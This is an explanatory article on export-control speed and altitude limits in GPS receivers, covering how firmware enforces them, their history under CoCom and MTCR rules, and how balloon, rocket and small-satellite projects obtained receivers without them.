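The speed test applies to receivers "capable of providing navigation information" above 600 m/s. It is unclear whether this includes a receiver whose electronics could work at 2,000 m/s but are limited by a few lines of firmware. Under the MTCR's definition of "capable of", the maker's intention doesn't matter, so on a strict reading a receiver with an easily removable cut-off might still count as capable. The Bureau widened its own definition of "capable of" for missile technology in 2005, and Gearity warned at the time that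 this could bring more items under control.

Makers evidently read the test more leniently, since a firmware cut-off would otherwise be pointless. The Bureau's guidance doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't mention speed. It says commercial receivers usually fall under 7A994 because they lack decryption and adaptive antennas.

Officials have written a more exact test in the American rules on encryption. Entry 5A002, in the eCFR, covers products whose encryption works when sold or can be switched on by the owner by any means other than "secure 'cryptographic activation'", roughly a lock that only a protected code can open. A maker can therefore ship a product with strong encryption inside and keep it outside this entry if the lock is good enough. Exporters must supply technical details on request so that officials can check. The entry also covers the tokens that open such locks.

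The receiver entry sets no standard for the cut-off, doesn't require the maker to protect the firmware against changes, and includes no test for officials to run. It treats a cut-off that a hobbyist could remove in an afternoon the same as one built permanently into the silicon.

Under the MTCR's annex, permission to export a product also covers later software that corrects its defects, as long as the software does not otherwise improve the product's capability or performance. A firmware update that removes a speed limit would fail that condition, so the original permission would not cover it.

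### A phone, a sounding rocket and a small satellite

An ordinary phone would fall outside 7A105 even without a cut-off, because its GPS receiver was not designed for missiles or for airborne use, so the 600 m/s test does not apply. Using a phone on an aeroplane does not make it aviation equipment. In the United States, a typical commercial GPS receiver falls under 7A994. Separate entries cover encryption and other features of the phone.

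**A receiver for a sounding rocket.** A sounding rocket carries scientific instruments to high altitude and falls back without going into orbit. A receiver designed for a large one is controlled because of its purpose, even if it has a cut-off. The MTCR annex measures a rocket's range along whatever path would take it furthest, even if its owners only ever fire it straight up. Without air resistance, the greatest range is twice the greatest height, so a research rocket that can lift 500 kg to 150 km is treated like a missile with a range of 300 km. A receiver designed for that rocket comes under the MTCR's entry at any speed, and if it is specially designed for such rockets, it is also on the US Munitions List.

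Suppose students build a much smaller rocket that lifts a few kilograms to 100 km. In the same model, it needs a speed of about 1,400 m/s. If their receiver works at that speed and its maker designed it for airborne use, it falls under 7A105. A 600 m/s cut-off would take it off that part of the list but make it nearly useless. It could give a position only near the ground and above about 82 km, because the rocket would travel faster than 600 m/s in between.

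The rocket itself may also need a licence. The Munitions List exempts hobby rockets made of paper, wood, fibreglass or plastic that fly on certified motors, but only if they have no "active controls (e.g., RF, GPS)". A hobby rocket that steers by GPS loses the exemption even if its receiver has a cut-off.

A receiver on a small satellite in low orbit moves at about 7,700 m/s, so it can't have a 600 m/s cut-off. The American rules treat it mainly as a spacecraft part. Kim places receivers for use in space under a different entry, 9A515.x, and notes that they are eligible for an exception that allows exports to 37 allied countries without an individual licence. The exporter still has to meet the exception's conditions.

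The MTCR's text is less clear about whether receivers on satellites are covered, because it doesn't define "airborne" and satellites operate in space. Members may export a receiver as part of a complete satellite, but the annex doesn't extend this allowance to a receiver shipped separately to a satellite builder. A European maker of such receivers would have to ask its licensing authority whether 7A105 applies.

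In these examples, the phone doesn't need a cut-off, and the rockets and the satellite can't use one. The cut-off is most useful to a company that sells receiver modules to makers of drones and light aircraft. Those modules are for airborne use, so without a cut-off they come under 7A105 and need a licence for most destinations. An ordinary module with a cut-off falls under 7A994, and the limit doesn't affect buyers because their aircraft never approach 600 m/s. If the company uses the same chip in modules for cars and phones, putting the cut-off in all of them may be simplest.

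## How do manufacturers build the limit into a receiver?

Manufacturers build the limit into the receiver's software. The receiver computes its speed and altitude as usual, then the firmware compares them with stored limits before releasing the result. Because the antenna and radio circuits are the same with or without the limit, a manufacturer can sell the same hardware in capped and uncapped versions, and a customs officer usually can't tell them apart.

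### From the antenna to the output

According to Trimble's *Copernicus GPS Receiver*, a data sheet from December 2006, the Copernicus is a module 19 mm square that weighs 1.7 grams. It contains a complete receiver apart from the antenna and the power supply. A signal passes through it, as through most receivers, in five steps:

1. The antenna picks up all the satellites in view at once, on the same frequency of 1,575.42 MHz.
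2. The radio front end amplifies this mixture, filters out other frequencies and converts what is left into a stream of numbers.
3. The tracking loops separate the satellites. Each satellite repeats its own code of 1,023 steps every thousandth of a second, and the receiver shifts a copy of that code in time and frequency until the two match. The shift in time is the basis for the distance, and the shift in frequency is the Doppler shift. The Copernicus can follow 12 satellites simultaneously.
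4. The processor combines these measurements into a navigation solution. Many receivers use a Kalman filter, a method that predicts the next position and velocity from the last ones and then corrects the prediction with new measurements.
5. The receiver sends the solution to a screen or to another computer. The Copernicus does this once a second.

The receiver applies the limit after it computes its position and speed but before it reports them. Inventek Systems applies its export test to the solution from the Kalman filter, before the receiver reports a location. Trimble's *4000SSi User Guide* (1995), the manual for a surveying receiver, likewise describes a cut-off that applies when the speed or altitude is "computed to be" too high.

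Engineers could hardly place the check before the step where the firmware calculates speed and altitude. The tracking loops measure Doppler shifts, which combine the receiver's motion with the satellite's. A receiver moving at 515 m/s contributes at most 2.7 kHz to the shift, while a stationary receiver can measure up to about 4.9 kHz because the satellite may be approaching at about 930 m/s. The firmware can separate the two motions only by solving the equations for several satellites together, and it also has to solve them to find the altitude.

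### What the receiver withholds

According to the 4000SSi manual, when the receiver exceeds either limit, it blanks every position and speed on its display and fills the corresponding fields in its serial output with zeros. It restores the values as soon as it is back within both limits.

Trimble also zeroed the raw measurements from step 3. Otherwise, another computer could have bypassed the cut-off by using those measurements to solve the equations.

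The limit did not affect the 4000SSi's internal log, however, so the receiver kept tracking satellites and recording data throughout. This was a sensible compromise because a missile needs its position during the flight, while a scientist can often wait until someone recovers the instrument.

The Trimble R7, a later surveying receiver, uses a harsher method. According to the *R7 User Manual*, it resets continuously until it is back within the limits. After each reset, it has to find the satellites again and compute a new solution before the firmware can check the limits again. Receivers in Trimble's SPS series also stop all logging, so they keep no record of that part of the flight.

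A reset also delays the return to normal. Trimble's *Copernicus GPS Receiver Reference Manual* (2008) gives typical start-up times of about 3 seconds with recent satellite data in memory and 39 seconds without any. Those figures are for a different product, but they suggest roughly how long a user might wait on the way down.

Manufacturers also differ in whether they tell the user what has happened. A careless program might accept a row of zeros as a valid position, because zero latitude and zero longitude is a real place in the Gulf of Guinea. The *AG-STAR User Manual*, for a farming receiver, lists a status code for exceeding height or velocity limits under export licensing restrictions, separate from the codes for ordinary failures such as too few satellites. NovAtel, a maker of high-precision receivers, includes an "Export restriction" flag in the status report of its OEM7 line. These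 indicators help an engineer distinguish the limit from a fault such as a broken antenna.

### "And" or "or" in the code

The whole test takes a few lines. In the first reading, the receiver must exceed both thresholds before the firmware withholds anything:

```
solve for position and velocity
speed    = length of the velocity vector
altitude = height part of the position

if speed > 515 m/s AND altitude > 18,000 m:
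    withhold the result
else:
    send the result
```

In the second reading, either threshold is enough, and only one line changes:

```
if speed > 515 m/s OR altitude > 18,000 m:
```

Some manufacturers use a simpler test and check only the speed. The table runs three vehicles through all three versions.

| Vehicle | Speed | Altitude | Speed AND altitude | Speed OR altitude | Speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
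| Balloon | 15 m/s | 30 km | sends | withholds | sends |
| Fast, low rocket | 700 m/s | 5 km | sends | withholds | withholds |
| Satellite | 7,700 m/s | 400 km | withholds | withholds | withholds |

The balloon is above the altitude threshold but far below the speed threshold, while the rocket is above the speed threshold but below the altitude threshold. A receiver that shuts off only when it exceeds both thresholds would therefore keep working on either craft, but one that shuts off when it exceeds either threshold would stop on both. The satellite exceeds both thresholds, so its receiver would shut off under every version of the limit.

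The old export rules restricted receivers that could work above 515 m/s and 18 km at the same time, so a 515 m/s speed limit was enough to satisfy them. The same limit also satisfies the current 600 m/s test. A manufacturer can therefore comply with both sets of rules by limiting only speed, which leaves the receiver usable on high-altitude balloons.

Many manufacturers chose the "or" version, in which the receiver stops output when it exceeds either limit. A contributor to *Question about ZED-F9P GPS implementation*, a thread on the electronics seller SparkFun's forum, guessed that this was the easiest way to avoid any risk of breaking the rules. That seems plausible, because the "or" version also stops output in every case where the "and" version would, so an engineer who is unsure how to read the rule can use it safely. Surveyors, the main customers for receivers like the 4000SSi, would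 never notice the difference.

Careless wording may have added to the confusion. The specifications of one vehicle-tracking receiver give its operating limits as an altitude below 18,000 m "or" a speed below 515 m/s, with a note that the two limits can't both be exceeded. This describes when the receiver works, whereas the code above describes when it stops. A receiver that works below 18,000 m *or* below 515 m/s stops only when it is above 18,000 m *and* above 515 m/s:

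$$\text{not}\,(h < 18\ \text{km}\ \text{or}\ v < 515\ \text{m/s}) \;=\; (h \ge 18\ \text{km}\ \text{and}\ v \ge 515\ \text{m/s})$$

A reader who skips the note would probably conclude the opposite.

### Figures from the manuals

| Receiver | Speed limit | Altitude limit | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Trimble units, about 1991 | 400 m/s | 20 km | not stated |
| Trimble 4000SSi, 1995 | 1,000 knots | 18 km | either is exceeded |
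| Trimble Copernicus, 2006–2008 | 515 m/s | none listed | speed is exceeded |
| u-blox M8 | 500 m/s | 50 km | not stated |
| Trimble Alloy, 2025 | 1,000 knots | 18 km | either is exceeded |
| Trimble SPS series, 2026 | 600 m/s | 18 km | either is exceeded |

The Copernicus entry contradicts Raveon's account, in which the module stops at either the speed or the altitude limit and keeps resetting. Trimble's data sheet lists only one "COCOM" limit for the module, a velocity of 515 m/s, and the specifications in the 2008 manual also give a speed but no altitude. Raveon's text matches the notice in Trimble's surveying manuals almost word for word, so somebody at Raveon probably copied the notice and changed the product name. If so, the Copernicus would keep working on a high-altitude balloon.

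Raveon's mistaken claim that every exportable receiver must have a limit also seems to come from Trimble. The same sentence is in the 4000SSi manual of 1995 and is still in Trimble's *Legal information* (2026), the notice for the SPS series.

That notice, from July 2026, does have a new speed limit of 600 m/s, whereas an earlier version of Trimble's *Legal information* for the same receivers had 1,000 knots. The change is probably recent, because Trimble still gave 1,000 knots for two other receivers in spring 2025, in the *Legal information* (2025) for the R10 and the *Legal information* (2025) for the Alloy. The MTCR had moved to 600 m/s more than 20 years earlier. Trimble kept the 18 km ceiling even though the American, EU and British lists no longer contain one, but a company has little reason to revisit an existing limit if customers don't complain about it.

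The Swiss company u-blox lists operational limits of 500 m/s and 50 km for its M8 receivers. The speed limit is below both the old and the new export thresholds. The altitude limit doesn't match any of the export rules, so it may have been set for engineering reasons.

Some manufacturers don't publish the speed and altitude limits. NavCom's *SF-3050 User Guide* warns that American arms export rules restrict the receiver's output above "predetermined values of velocity and altitude", which it describes as far beyond normal use. The warning doesn't give the values or specify whether the receiver must exceed both before its output is restricted.

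### Buying a receiver without the limit

Manufacturers have long removed the limit for customers who qualify. The NASA engineer who posted the 1991 briefing wrote that his laboratory needed to use its Trimble and Ashtech receivers in low Earth orbit, so it promised in writing not to export them and got the limits removed. He said the limits were only in the software of the receiver's microprocessor, and that the tracking loops could handle much higher speeds.

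By 1996 at least one manufacturer was advertising such versions to American buyers, in the specification sheet discussed in Adams's exchange on the Cypherpunks list.

Selling the option this way lets a manufacturer design and test one receiver and choose the firmware at the end. NovAtel appears to do something similar, since its status report has flags for a faulty authorisation code and for a model that isn't valid for the receiver. Companies generally use codes like these to sell the same hardware with different features switched on.

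Other receivers are made for rockets from the start. L3Harris (2025), an American defence company, sells a GPS unit for launch vehicles that tolerates radiation and reports position and velocity ten times a second without extrapolating between measurements. The buyer pays for these features as well as for the absence of a speed limit.

### Limits that come from engineering

A receiver without an export cut-off may still fail in orbit, because the Doppler shift becomes too large for it to find the satellites. The shift from the receiver's own motion is at most

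$$\Delta f = \frac{v}{c}\,f$$

With $f$ = 1,575.42 MHz, this comes to about 40 kHz at the orbital speed of 7,700 m/s.

When a receiver starts up, it has to find both the frequency shift of a satellite's signal and the timing of its code, so it tries combinations of the two. If it moves the code half a step at a time, it has 2,046 timings to test. A stationary receiver has to allow for a shift of up to 4.9 kHz from the satellite's motion and, if its crystal is off by one part in a million, another 1.6 kHz from its own clock. If it tests frequencies 500 Hz apart, it needs 26 of them to cover the total of 6.5 kHz in either direction. The table adds the effect of the receiver's own motion.

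| Speed of the receiver | Shift from its own motion | Range to search | Combinations per satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0 | ±6.5 kHz | 53,000 |
| 515 m/s | 2.7 kHz | ±9.2 kHz | 76,000 |
| 1,700 m/s (300 km missile) | 8.9 kHz | ±15.4 kHz | 127,000 |
| 7,700 m/s (low orbit) | 40.5 kHz | ±47 kHz | 385,000 |

A receiver in orbit therefore has about seven times as many combinations to try as one on the ground. If its designers didn't allow for such large shifts, it may not find any satellites. A receiver for orbit needs both this wider search and firmware without a cut-off.

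At 1,000 knots, the receiver's motion adds a smaller Doppler shift than the satellites' motion already causes, so an ordinary receiver needs little or no redesign to work at that speed. Even the missile's speed only roughly doubles the range of frequencies the receiver must search. The export limit is a policy decision that applies at speeds where the electronics would otherwise keep working.

Acceleration is a separate difficulty because the tracking loops have to keep up as the shift changes. The table's figure of 1,700 m/s is for a missile that gets all its speed at launch. With a 60-second burn, the missile needs only about 1,530 m/s when the engine stops, so it gains about 25.5 m/s every second. That is 2.6 times the acceleration of gravity (2.6 g), and it changes the shift by up to 134 Hz per second. The M8's rating of 4 g is high enough for this, but Trimble's 2008 data sheet, *Copernicus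 II GPS Receiver*, gives a rating of only 2 g. A receiver may well keep working beyond the acceleration its manufacturer vouches for, so a government couldn't rely on these ratings to keep receivers out of missiles.

### Motion models

Many receivers also have a setting for the expected kind of movement, usually called a motion model or dynamic model. When this is set for a car, the firmware can treat a sudden jump of 200 metres as a signal error and smooth it out, which makes the position steadier. The setting can also act as a limit, because the firmware can reject solutions that are impossible for a car, such as an altitude of 20 km.

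The manual for the *ZED-F9K*, a u-blox module, lists the limits for each model. These are some of them:

| Model | Maximum altitude | Maximum horizontal speed |
|---|---|---|
| At sea | 500 m | 25 m/s |
| Automotive | 6,000 m | 100 m/s |
| Pedestrian | 9,000 m | 30 m/s |
| Portable | 12,000 m | 310 m/s |
| Airborne, under 1 g | 80,000 m | 100 m/s |
| Airborne, under 4 g | 80,000 m | 500 m/s |

A balloon carrying this module in its portable setting could lose its position at 12 km, well below the 18 km export limit. Changing the setting to an airborne model would solve the problem, though the owner might mistakenly blame CoCom. Paul, another contributor to the SparkFun thread, reported that the related MAX-M8Q worked very well on weather balloons far above 30 km when set to an airborne model.

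The vertical speeds in the same manual show that these limits were not set for export control. In the airborne model for up to 4 g, the maximum is 20,000 m/s, well above the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. To keep a receiver from working on a rocket going straight up, u-blox needs a separate check.

Inventek's firmware applies the two kinds of limit separately. For a customer who wanted to fly to 135,000 feet (about 41 km), the company raised the altitude ceiling on Kalman filter solutions but left the export test unchanged. The receiver still had to pass that test before reporting a location. A receiver fails the test only if it is both too fast and too high, so one on a slow balloon passes.

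Users can't always tell an export cut-off from a limit set by the receiver's filter. One maker of small modules lowered a receiver's published ceiling from 18 km to 10 km, and its support staff told a customer that above either limit the receiver repeatedly loses its position for several seconds and then regains it for several seconds. An export cut-off that keeps resetting could cause this, but so could a filter that keeps rejecting its own solutions.

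### What a customs officer can see

In 1998, the US government produced an illustrated handbook to help officials recognise the items on the MTCR's list. Photographs are a useful guide to large items, such as rockets in the most sensitive category, which are typically at least 8 metres long.

The MTCR Annex Handbook says that the altitude and velocity limits are in firmware inside a GPS receiver's microcircuits, so officials cannot always tell controlled receivers from uncontrolled ones by eye. It describes the receivers as often only a few centimetres across and packed like other small, expensive electronics. It advises officials to use the model, serial number and accompanying documents to determine whether a receiver is controlled. The introduction to the 2017 edition says more generally that officials decide an item's status case by case from its technical specifications (MTCR, 2017).

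An inspector learns little by switching the receiver on, because capped and uncapped receivers behave identically when stationary on a bench near sea level. To trigger the limit, the inspector would have to feed the receiver artificial satellite signals that imitate a fast, high flight. Laboratories have simulators that can do this, but they aren't practical for checking parcels at a port, especially when a parcel may hold a reel of 500 modules.

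So customs officers depend on paperwork, which has several weaknesses:

- **It may leave the limit out.** The Copernicus II data sheet lists no export limit. An officer can't tell from it whether the receiver has no limit or Trimble just didn't mention one.
- **It may not give the figures.** NavCom's warning confirms that there is a limit but not whether it is below 600 m/s.
- **It may be wrong.** Raveon had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about the Copernicus, and its description still doesn't match Trimble's.
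- **It may be out of date.** Documents describe the receiver as it left the factory. If someone has changed the firmware since, the label and the serial number are still the same.

A serial number is more useful, because the manufacturer can look up which version it sold and to whom. But this only works if the officer already suspects something and the manufacturer has kept good records and is willing to answer. The border check therefore works best for receivers from large, cooperative companies, whose exports were probably the least worrying.

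## How durable has the limit been, and whom has it hindered?

The speed limit has lasted for more than 30 years and is still in most ordinary receivers. The altitude limit has been less durable, because balloonists fly far above 18 km and several makers now sell receivers that work at those altitudes. Amateur rocket builders and university satellite teams have had the most trouble. Their rockets and satellites can't stay below the speed limit, so they have had to find a maker willing to remove it.

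### Balloons

Some balloonists have lost GPS at the altitude limit. In *GPS above 18 km*, a SparkFun forum thread, a user called Geko reported that a balloon launched the day before had lost GPS at 18 km. The builder's notes in SparkFun's *HAB* say that receivers that stop at this height have caused problems at some amateur launches.

A balloon that climbs at a typical 5 m/s takes 40 minutes to rise from 18 km to 30 km. Its team gets no GPS position from it during that time or the first part of the fall.

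Balloonists can avoid losing their GPS readings by buying a receiver that stops only when it is both too fast and too high, so the limit mostly means they have to research receivers before buying one. Society of Robots, a hobbyist site whose balloons reached about 36 km at no more than about 50 m/s, advises readers to study the data sheet and then ask people who have flown the same model. Even a test flight may not show whether a receiver works above the altitude limit. The SparkFun builder was happy with a receiver whose last reading came from 17,259 metres, which could mean the balloon went no higher or the receiver stopped soon afterwards.

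Another workaround is to carry a second tracker. *PhoneSat* (Safyan, 2011) describes a project to build a satellite around an ordinary smartphone, with balloon test flights to 30 km. Safyan lists the phone's GPS as "restricted", and the team tracked the balloons with a separate radio beacon.

By the end of the decade, suitable receivers were easy to find. *An open source toolkit for the tracking, termination and recovery* (2019) describes a system with small u-blox receivers in both the tracking beacon and the device that cuts the payload loose. *GNSS Radio Occultation on Aerial Platforms with Commercial Off-The-Shelf Receivers* reports a November 2020 flight in which the team's own balloon carried a standard Swift Navigation receiver to 31.7 km. The team ended the flight early because the wind was taking the balloon towards the Rocky Mountains. Among balloonists, the limit now mainly hinders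 those who buy the wrong model.

### Rockets

A rocket that flies high also flies fast, so its builders can't get around the limits by choosing a different ordinary receiver. Bruce, a member of a rocketry forum, wanted to try for a hobby altitude record and asked which receiver would work above 150,000 feet (about 46 km). Even without air resistance, a rocket would have to leave the ground at about 950 m/s to coast that high.

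Copenhagen Suborbitals, a Danish group of volunteers who want to send a person into space on a home-made rocket, got receivers without the limit in 2013. According to Slashdot's *Bypassing US GPS Limits For Active Guided Rockets*, governments had recently relaxed the rules, but the hardware was still hard to obtain. Co-founder Kristian von Bengtson wrote that "diplomacy and trust is the key to unlock this", and thought the supplier had agreed only because the group was clearly peaceful and needed very few units.

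NASA had found it much easier to get a receiver without the limits 12 years earlier. *Flight Performance Evaluation of Three GPS Receivers for Sounding Rocket Tracking*, by Bull, Diehl and colleagues, describes a flight from northern Sweden in February 2001 that reached 81 km and about 1,100 m/s. One of the three receivers was the Allstar, which NASA wanted to test because it was much cheaper than its usual model and "readily available with waivers to COCOM limits". The electronics in Denmark and Sweden were of the same general kind, but a supplier had no reason to wonder what NASA wanted them for.

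The Allstar flew with its limit switched off and no other special changes. It lost every satellite at lift-off, when the rocket's acceleration reached 17 g, but was tracking the necessary four again within seven seconds. While the rocket coasted above the atmosphere, the Allstar's positions agreed with those of NASA's usual, more expensive receiver to within 20 metres. Both receivers lost their positions during re-entry, perhaps because the antenna they shared had heated up.

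So removing the limit doesn't guarantee that a receiver can compute its position. An acceleration of 17 g changes the Doppler shift by nearly 900 hertz every second, more than six times the rate for the 300 km missile described earlier. A shift changing that fast may make a receiver lose the satellite signals long before it reaches any export threshold.

It can be hard to tell why a GPS receiver failed in flight, as with a student rocket from the University of Southern California. The students claimed to have passed 100 km, the usual boundary of space. UhClem, a member of a rocketry forum, noted from their flight report that both GPS receivers lost the satellites at launch, as expected, but then took surprisingly long to find them again. One, a u-blox with a ceiling of 50 km, got no position between the time the acceleration dropped below 4 g and the time the rocket reached that ceiling.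 UhClem suspected the rocket's other movements and its antennas.

The speed limit could also explain it. To coast from 50 km to 100 km, the rocket must have been moving at about 980 m/s as it passed 50 km, and it would have fallen back through that height at a similar speed. If the receiver had the 500 m/s limit that u-blox gives for its M8 series, it could not have reported a position until the air had slowed the rocket below that speed.

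Users' accounts of the limit aren't always reliable, because they often misstate it. GNU Radio (2017), in a post about an amateur rocket flight, puts the limit at Mach 1, but the actual limit of 1,000 knots is about Mach 1.5 near the ground. Inside GNSS's *GPS Receiver Performance On Board a LEO Satellite* calls the restrictions "NATO limits". Someone who thinks the limit is lower than it is may blame export rules for problems caused by a weak signal or a badly placed antenna.

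### Small satellites

Every satellite team that wants GPS has to find a receiver without the limit. University teams felt this most from about 2008, when they began to fly GPS on CubeSats, small satellites built from 10 cm cubes.

The best-documented case of the limit hindering a project is the Radio Aurora Explorer (RAX), a pair of 3 kg satellites that the University of Michigan built to study the upper atmosphere. In *Design and Implementation of the GPS Subsystem for the Radio Aurora Explorer*, Spangelo, Bennett and colleagues call removing the CoCom restrictions a "regulatory challenge". Some vendors couldn't remove them, so the team had fewer receivers to choose from. The team also had less than 11 months to design, build and deliver the first satellite, which left no time to develop its own receiver.

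The team chose a NovAtel receiver made for ground use. New firmware removed the limits and widened the range of Doppler shifts that the receiver searched. The receiver cost under $3,000, less than 2 percent of the $150,000 hardware and design budget. Receivers built for space cost a hundred to a thousand times as much, according to Spangelo and colleagues. Even at a hundred times the price, one receiver could have used up nearly a third of the $1 million budget for both satellites.

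The team behind Aalto-1, Finland's first satellite, picked a GPS receiver from the Finnish company Fastrax because Fastrax was willing to supply it without the usual restrictions, according to *Aalto-1, multi-payload CubeSat* (Praks, Mughal and colleagues, 2021). When the team was designing the satellite in the early 2010s, few companies sold ready-made GPS units for satellites that small.

The table gives the flights for which the teams recorded what they did.

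| Flight | Date | Height | Receiver | What the team did about the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA and DLR test rocket | February 2001 | 81 km | Allstar | got a waiver |
| CanX-2 satellite, Toronto | April 2008 | low orbit | NovAtel OEM4-G2L | had the limit removed |
| RAX-1 satellite, Michigan | November 2010 | 650 km | NovAtel OEMV-1 | had the firmware upgraded |
| PhoneSat balloon tests | 2011 | 30 km | smartphone | carried a separate beacon |
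| Aalto-1 satellite, Finland | June 2017 | 500 km | Fastrax IT03 | found a willing maker |
| Night Crew Labs balloon | November 2020 | 31.7 km | Swift Piksi Multi | used the standard product |

The limit was only one reason few early CubeSats carried GPS. Spangelo and colleagues name size, cost and power as the main obstacles. A typical space receiver drew 10 to 30 watts, while each RAX satellite generated about 5 watts on average. The NovAtel, an ordinary receiver with the limit removed, drew 1.1 watts, so it solved the power problem as well as the cost problem.

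The CanX-2 satellite used its receiver to study how the atmosphere bends GPS signals, which helps weather forecasters, at about a hundredth of the cost of COSMIC, a government mission with the same purpose. That work led to much larger commercial efforts. By 2021, commercial CubeSats were making more than 10,000 such measurements a day, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for the original COSMIC satellites. The limit has not stopped companies in this business from getting the receivers they need, which must work at orbital speed.

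### More makers in more countries

American companies dominated the GPS market when the limit appeared, but satellite builders today can choose from many suppliers. Weiss (2022), in a doctoral thesis from Berlin, lists at least a dozen receivers that fit the smallest CubeSats, among them products from Britain, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and Taiwan. The list includes older models, such as the one on CanX-2, so it somewhat overstates the growth since the early 2010s. But new candidates keep appearing, and Tschofen (2025), in *Evaluation of Commercial Off the Shelf GNSS*, tested low-cost receivers from u-blox and the New Zealand company Rakon with simulated signals for a satellite in low orbit.

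Some suppliers advertise receivers without the limit. In *Customised Dual-Frequency NovAtel OEM-719 GPS kit for nanosatellites*, the Danish company GomSpace promises "No COCOM limitations" but warns that export restrictions may apply in some markets. The warning is necessary because Denmark belongs to the MTCR and uses the EU's control list. A buyer can also try a supplier in another member state, but that supplier has to follow much the same rules.

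Buyers can more easily get a receiver without the limits from a supplier in their own country, because a domestic sale needs no export licence. Finland's first satellite carried a Finnish receiver, and the French satellite MICROSCOPE carried a French one. *Robust Software Development for University-Built Satellites* (2020) describes CubETH, a planned Swiss satellite with ten receivers from the Swiss company u-blox. The standard firmware for u-blox's M8 receivers stops working above 500 m/s, so the team would presumably have needed a special version.

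American companies lost business because of export rules. The National Academies' *CubeSats and Export Control*, an informal survey, found that the rules were holding back CubeSat technology in the United States while foreign vendors not subject to American arms rules met the demand. Some universities avoided working with foreign partners or kept foreign students away from hardware and software. The survey recommended relaxing the controls on several technologies, including GPS.

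Foreign competition can eventually change the rules. The United States used to restrict exports of anti-jam GPS antennas with more than three elements. Brad Parkinson, who led the original GPS programme, argued in November 2022 that the restriction no longer kept such antennas from America's potential enemies. According to GPS World, the government has since eased the rule.

Open trade in uncapped receivers developed more slowly than one might expect, though. A commenter on the 2013 Slashdot story was surprised that nobody on Alibaba, the Chinese wholesale site, was selling them. One anonymous comment is poor evidence about a whole market, but it fits the trouble Copenhagen Suborbitals had that year.

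### Satellites outside American control

The Russian, European and Chinese satellite navigation systems have had little effect on the American limit. The firmware checks the position after the receiver calculates it, so the cap still applies when a capped receiver switches from GPS to BeiDou.

The extra constellations give lawful users of uncapped receivers more satellite signals to use. In the balloon flights over Arizona, the instrument could have observed 680 satellites from all four systems rising or setting through the atmosphere over 120 hours. The team left out the GLONASS data because its quality was comparatively poor. The CubETH team planned to compare GPS and GLONASS in orbit. NASA's *Flight Testing GPS-Galileo Interoperability for Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Applications* describes a rocket flight in October 2024 that carried a GPS and Galileo receiver to about 115 km,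 in a joint project with European agencies and contractors.

Other users don't want the extra signals. The open-source balloon toolkit turns off its receiver's reception of GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou to save power.

The other satellite constellations have weakened American control over the signal. If the United States degraded GPS again, a receiver could use another system. This makes limits in receivers more important to a government that still wants some control, and explains why the MTCR's current list covers all the constellations by name.

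### Cheaper receivers

As receivers have become cheaper, more people have run into the limit. A student group can afford to put a $100 or even a $3,000 receiver on a balloon or a 3 kg satellite, but it couldn't have afforded one worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The balloon team from Night Crew Labs estimated in 2021 that a complete atmospheric sensor the size of a deck of cards could cost less than $1,000 if made in large enough numbers.

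Low prices also help keep the limit in place. A company may accept the work of applying for a licence for a $3,000 receiver, but it is unlikely to do so for a $10 module.

### Receivers written in software

In a software-defined receiver, a radio circuit turns the signals into numbers and a program on a general-purpose computer does the remaining processing. Whoever writes the program decides whether to include a cut-off, and published code need not contain one. Of all the changes since the 1990s, this one most directly undermines a limit in firmware, because the maker no longer controls the step where the limit applies.

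Customers had begun to gain control over the software before such receivers became common. One of the three receivers on the 2001 rocket flight, the Orion, used the same chips as the Allstar. The chip company offered a development system that let customers change the receiver's software, and engineers at DLR, the German space agency, used it to rewrite parts of the software for rockets. Their version tracked the satellites through lift-off and re-entry better than the Allstar did.

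Software-defined receivers have since worked in space. *Demonstration of a Space Capable Miniature Dual Frequency GNSS Receiver*, by Lightsey, Humphreys and colleagues, describes FOTON, a low-cost receiver from the University of Texas and Cornell University that flew on a sounding rocket in 2012 and measured the upper atmosphere. A few years later, the MICROSCOPE satellite carried a low-cost receiver built from commercial parts around an ordinary signal-processing chip. Engineers were still improving the receiver's performance while commissioning the satellite in orbit, according to *MICROSCOPE Satellite and its Drag-Free and Attitude Control System* (2020).

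Amateurs trying to avoid the limit have had mixed results. Philip Hahn and Paul Breed put a cheap radio receiver on a high-powered rocket and processed its recordings with open-source software, partly to avoid the CoCom limit. According to the GNU Radio post, they lost all the satellites when the motor ignited and got a position only briefly, near the top of the flight. *December High Powered Rocket Flight with RTL-SDR used for GPS Measurements* reports continuing trouble with reliability and noise on their earlier flights.

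They later did much better with the same kind of data. According to *Updates on using an RTL-SDR for GPS on a High Powered Rocket*, a different program recovered positions for almost the whole ascent, until the parachutes opened. A commercial receiver on the same rocket had failed for most of the flight. The program did not overcome the limit, because the flight had stayed just below it, and the commercial receiver must have failed for some other reason. The program worked from a recording after the rocket had landed, which is enough to find out how high a rocket went but not to steer one.

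Software-defined receivers have not replaced ordinary ones, and figures from small satellites suggest that weight and power use are the reasons. The MICROSCOPE receiver weighs 1 kg and draws 4 watts. Aalto-1's complete GPS unit draws about 0.16 watts, and the NovAtel receiver on RAX weighs 21.5 grams. The comparison is rough because MICROSCOPE is a much larger satellite with different needs, but a dedicated chip is the better choice for anything that runs on a small battery. Most people buy a dedicated chip, which has the limit built in.

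### Why makers keep the limit

Officials don't test whether a receiver's cut-off works, and anyone determined to get an uncapped receiver has several ways to do so. Yet Trimble and u-blox products still have the speed limit. There are three likely explanations, some better supported than others.

**Few customers need more.** This is certainly true for speed. Praks and colleagues put the number of CubeSats launched by about 2020 at just over a thousand, while phone makers sell more than a billion phones every year. A maker that ignored satellites and rockets would lose only a small share of its sales.

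Most weather balloons rise well above the 18 km altitude limit, and weather services launch them twice a day from more than 900 places, or about 650,000 times a year. This may be why manufacturers have relaxed the altitude limit but not the speed limit. The u-blox M8 works up to 50 km and Trimble listed no altitude limit for the Copernicus, but both stop working at about 500 m/s. Export rules also dropped their altitude test, which probably contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from customer demand.

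Weak demand explains why makers lose little by keeping the limit, but not why they added it, since leaving it out would be easier.

**One version for everyone is cheaper.** The satellite projects support this indirectly, since the receivers on CanX-2, RAX and the NOX satellite experiment described by Inside GNSS were all standard hardware with special firmware. But a company could just as well ship the uncapped version to everyone, so it needs another reason to make the capped version standard.

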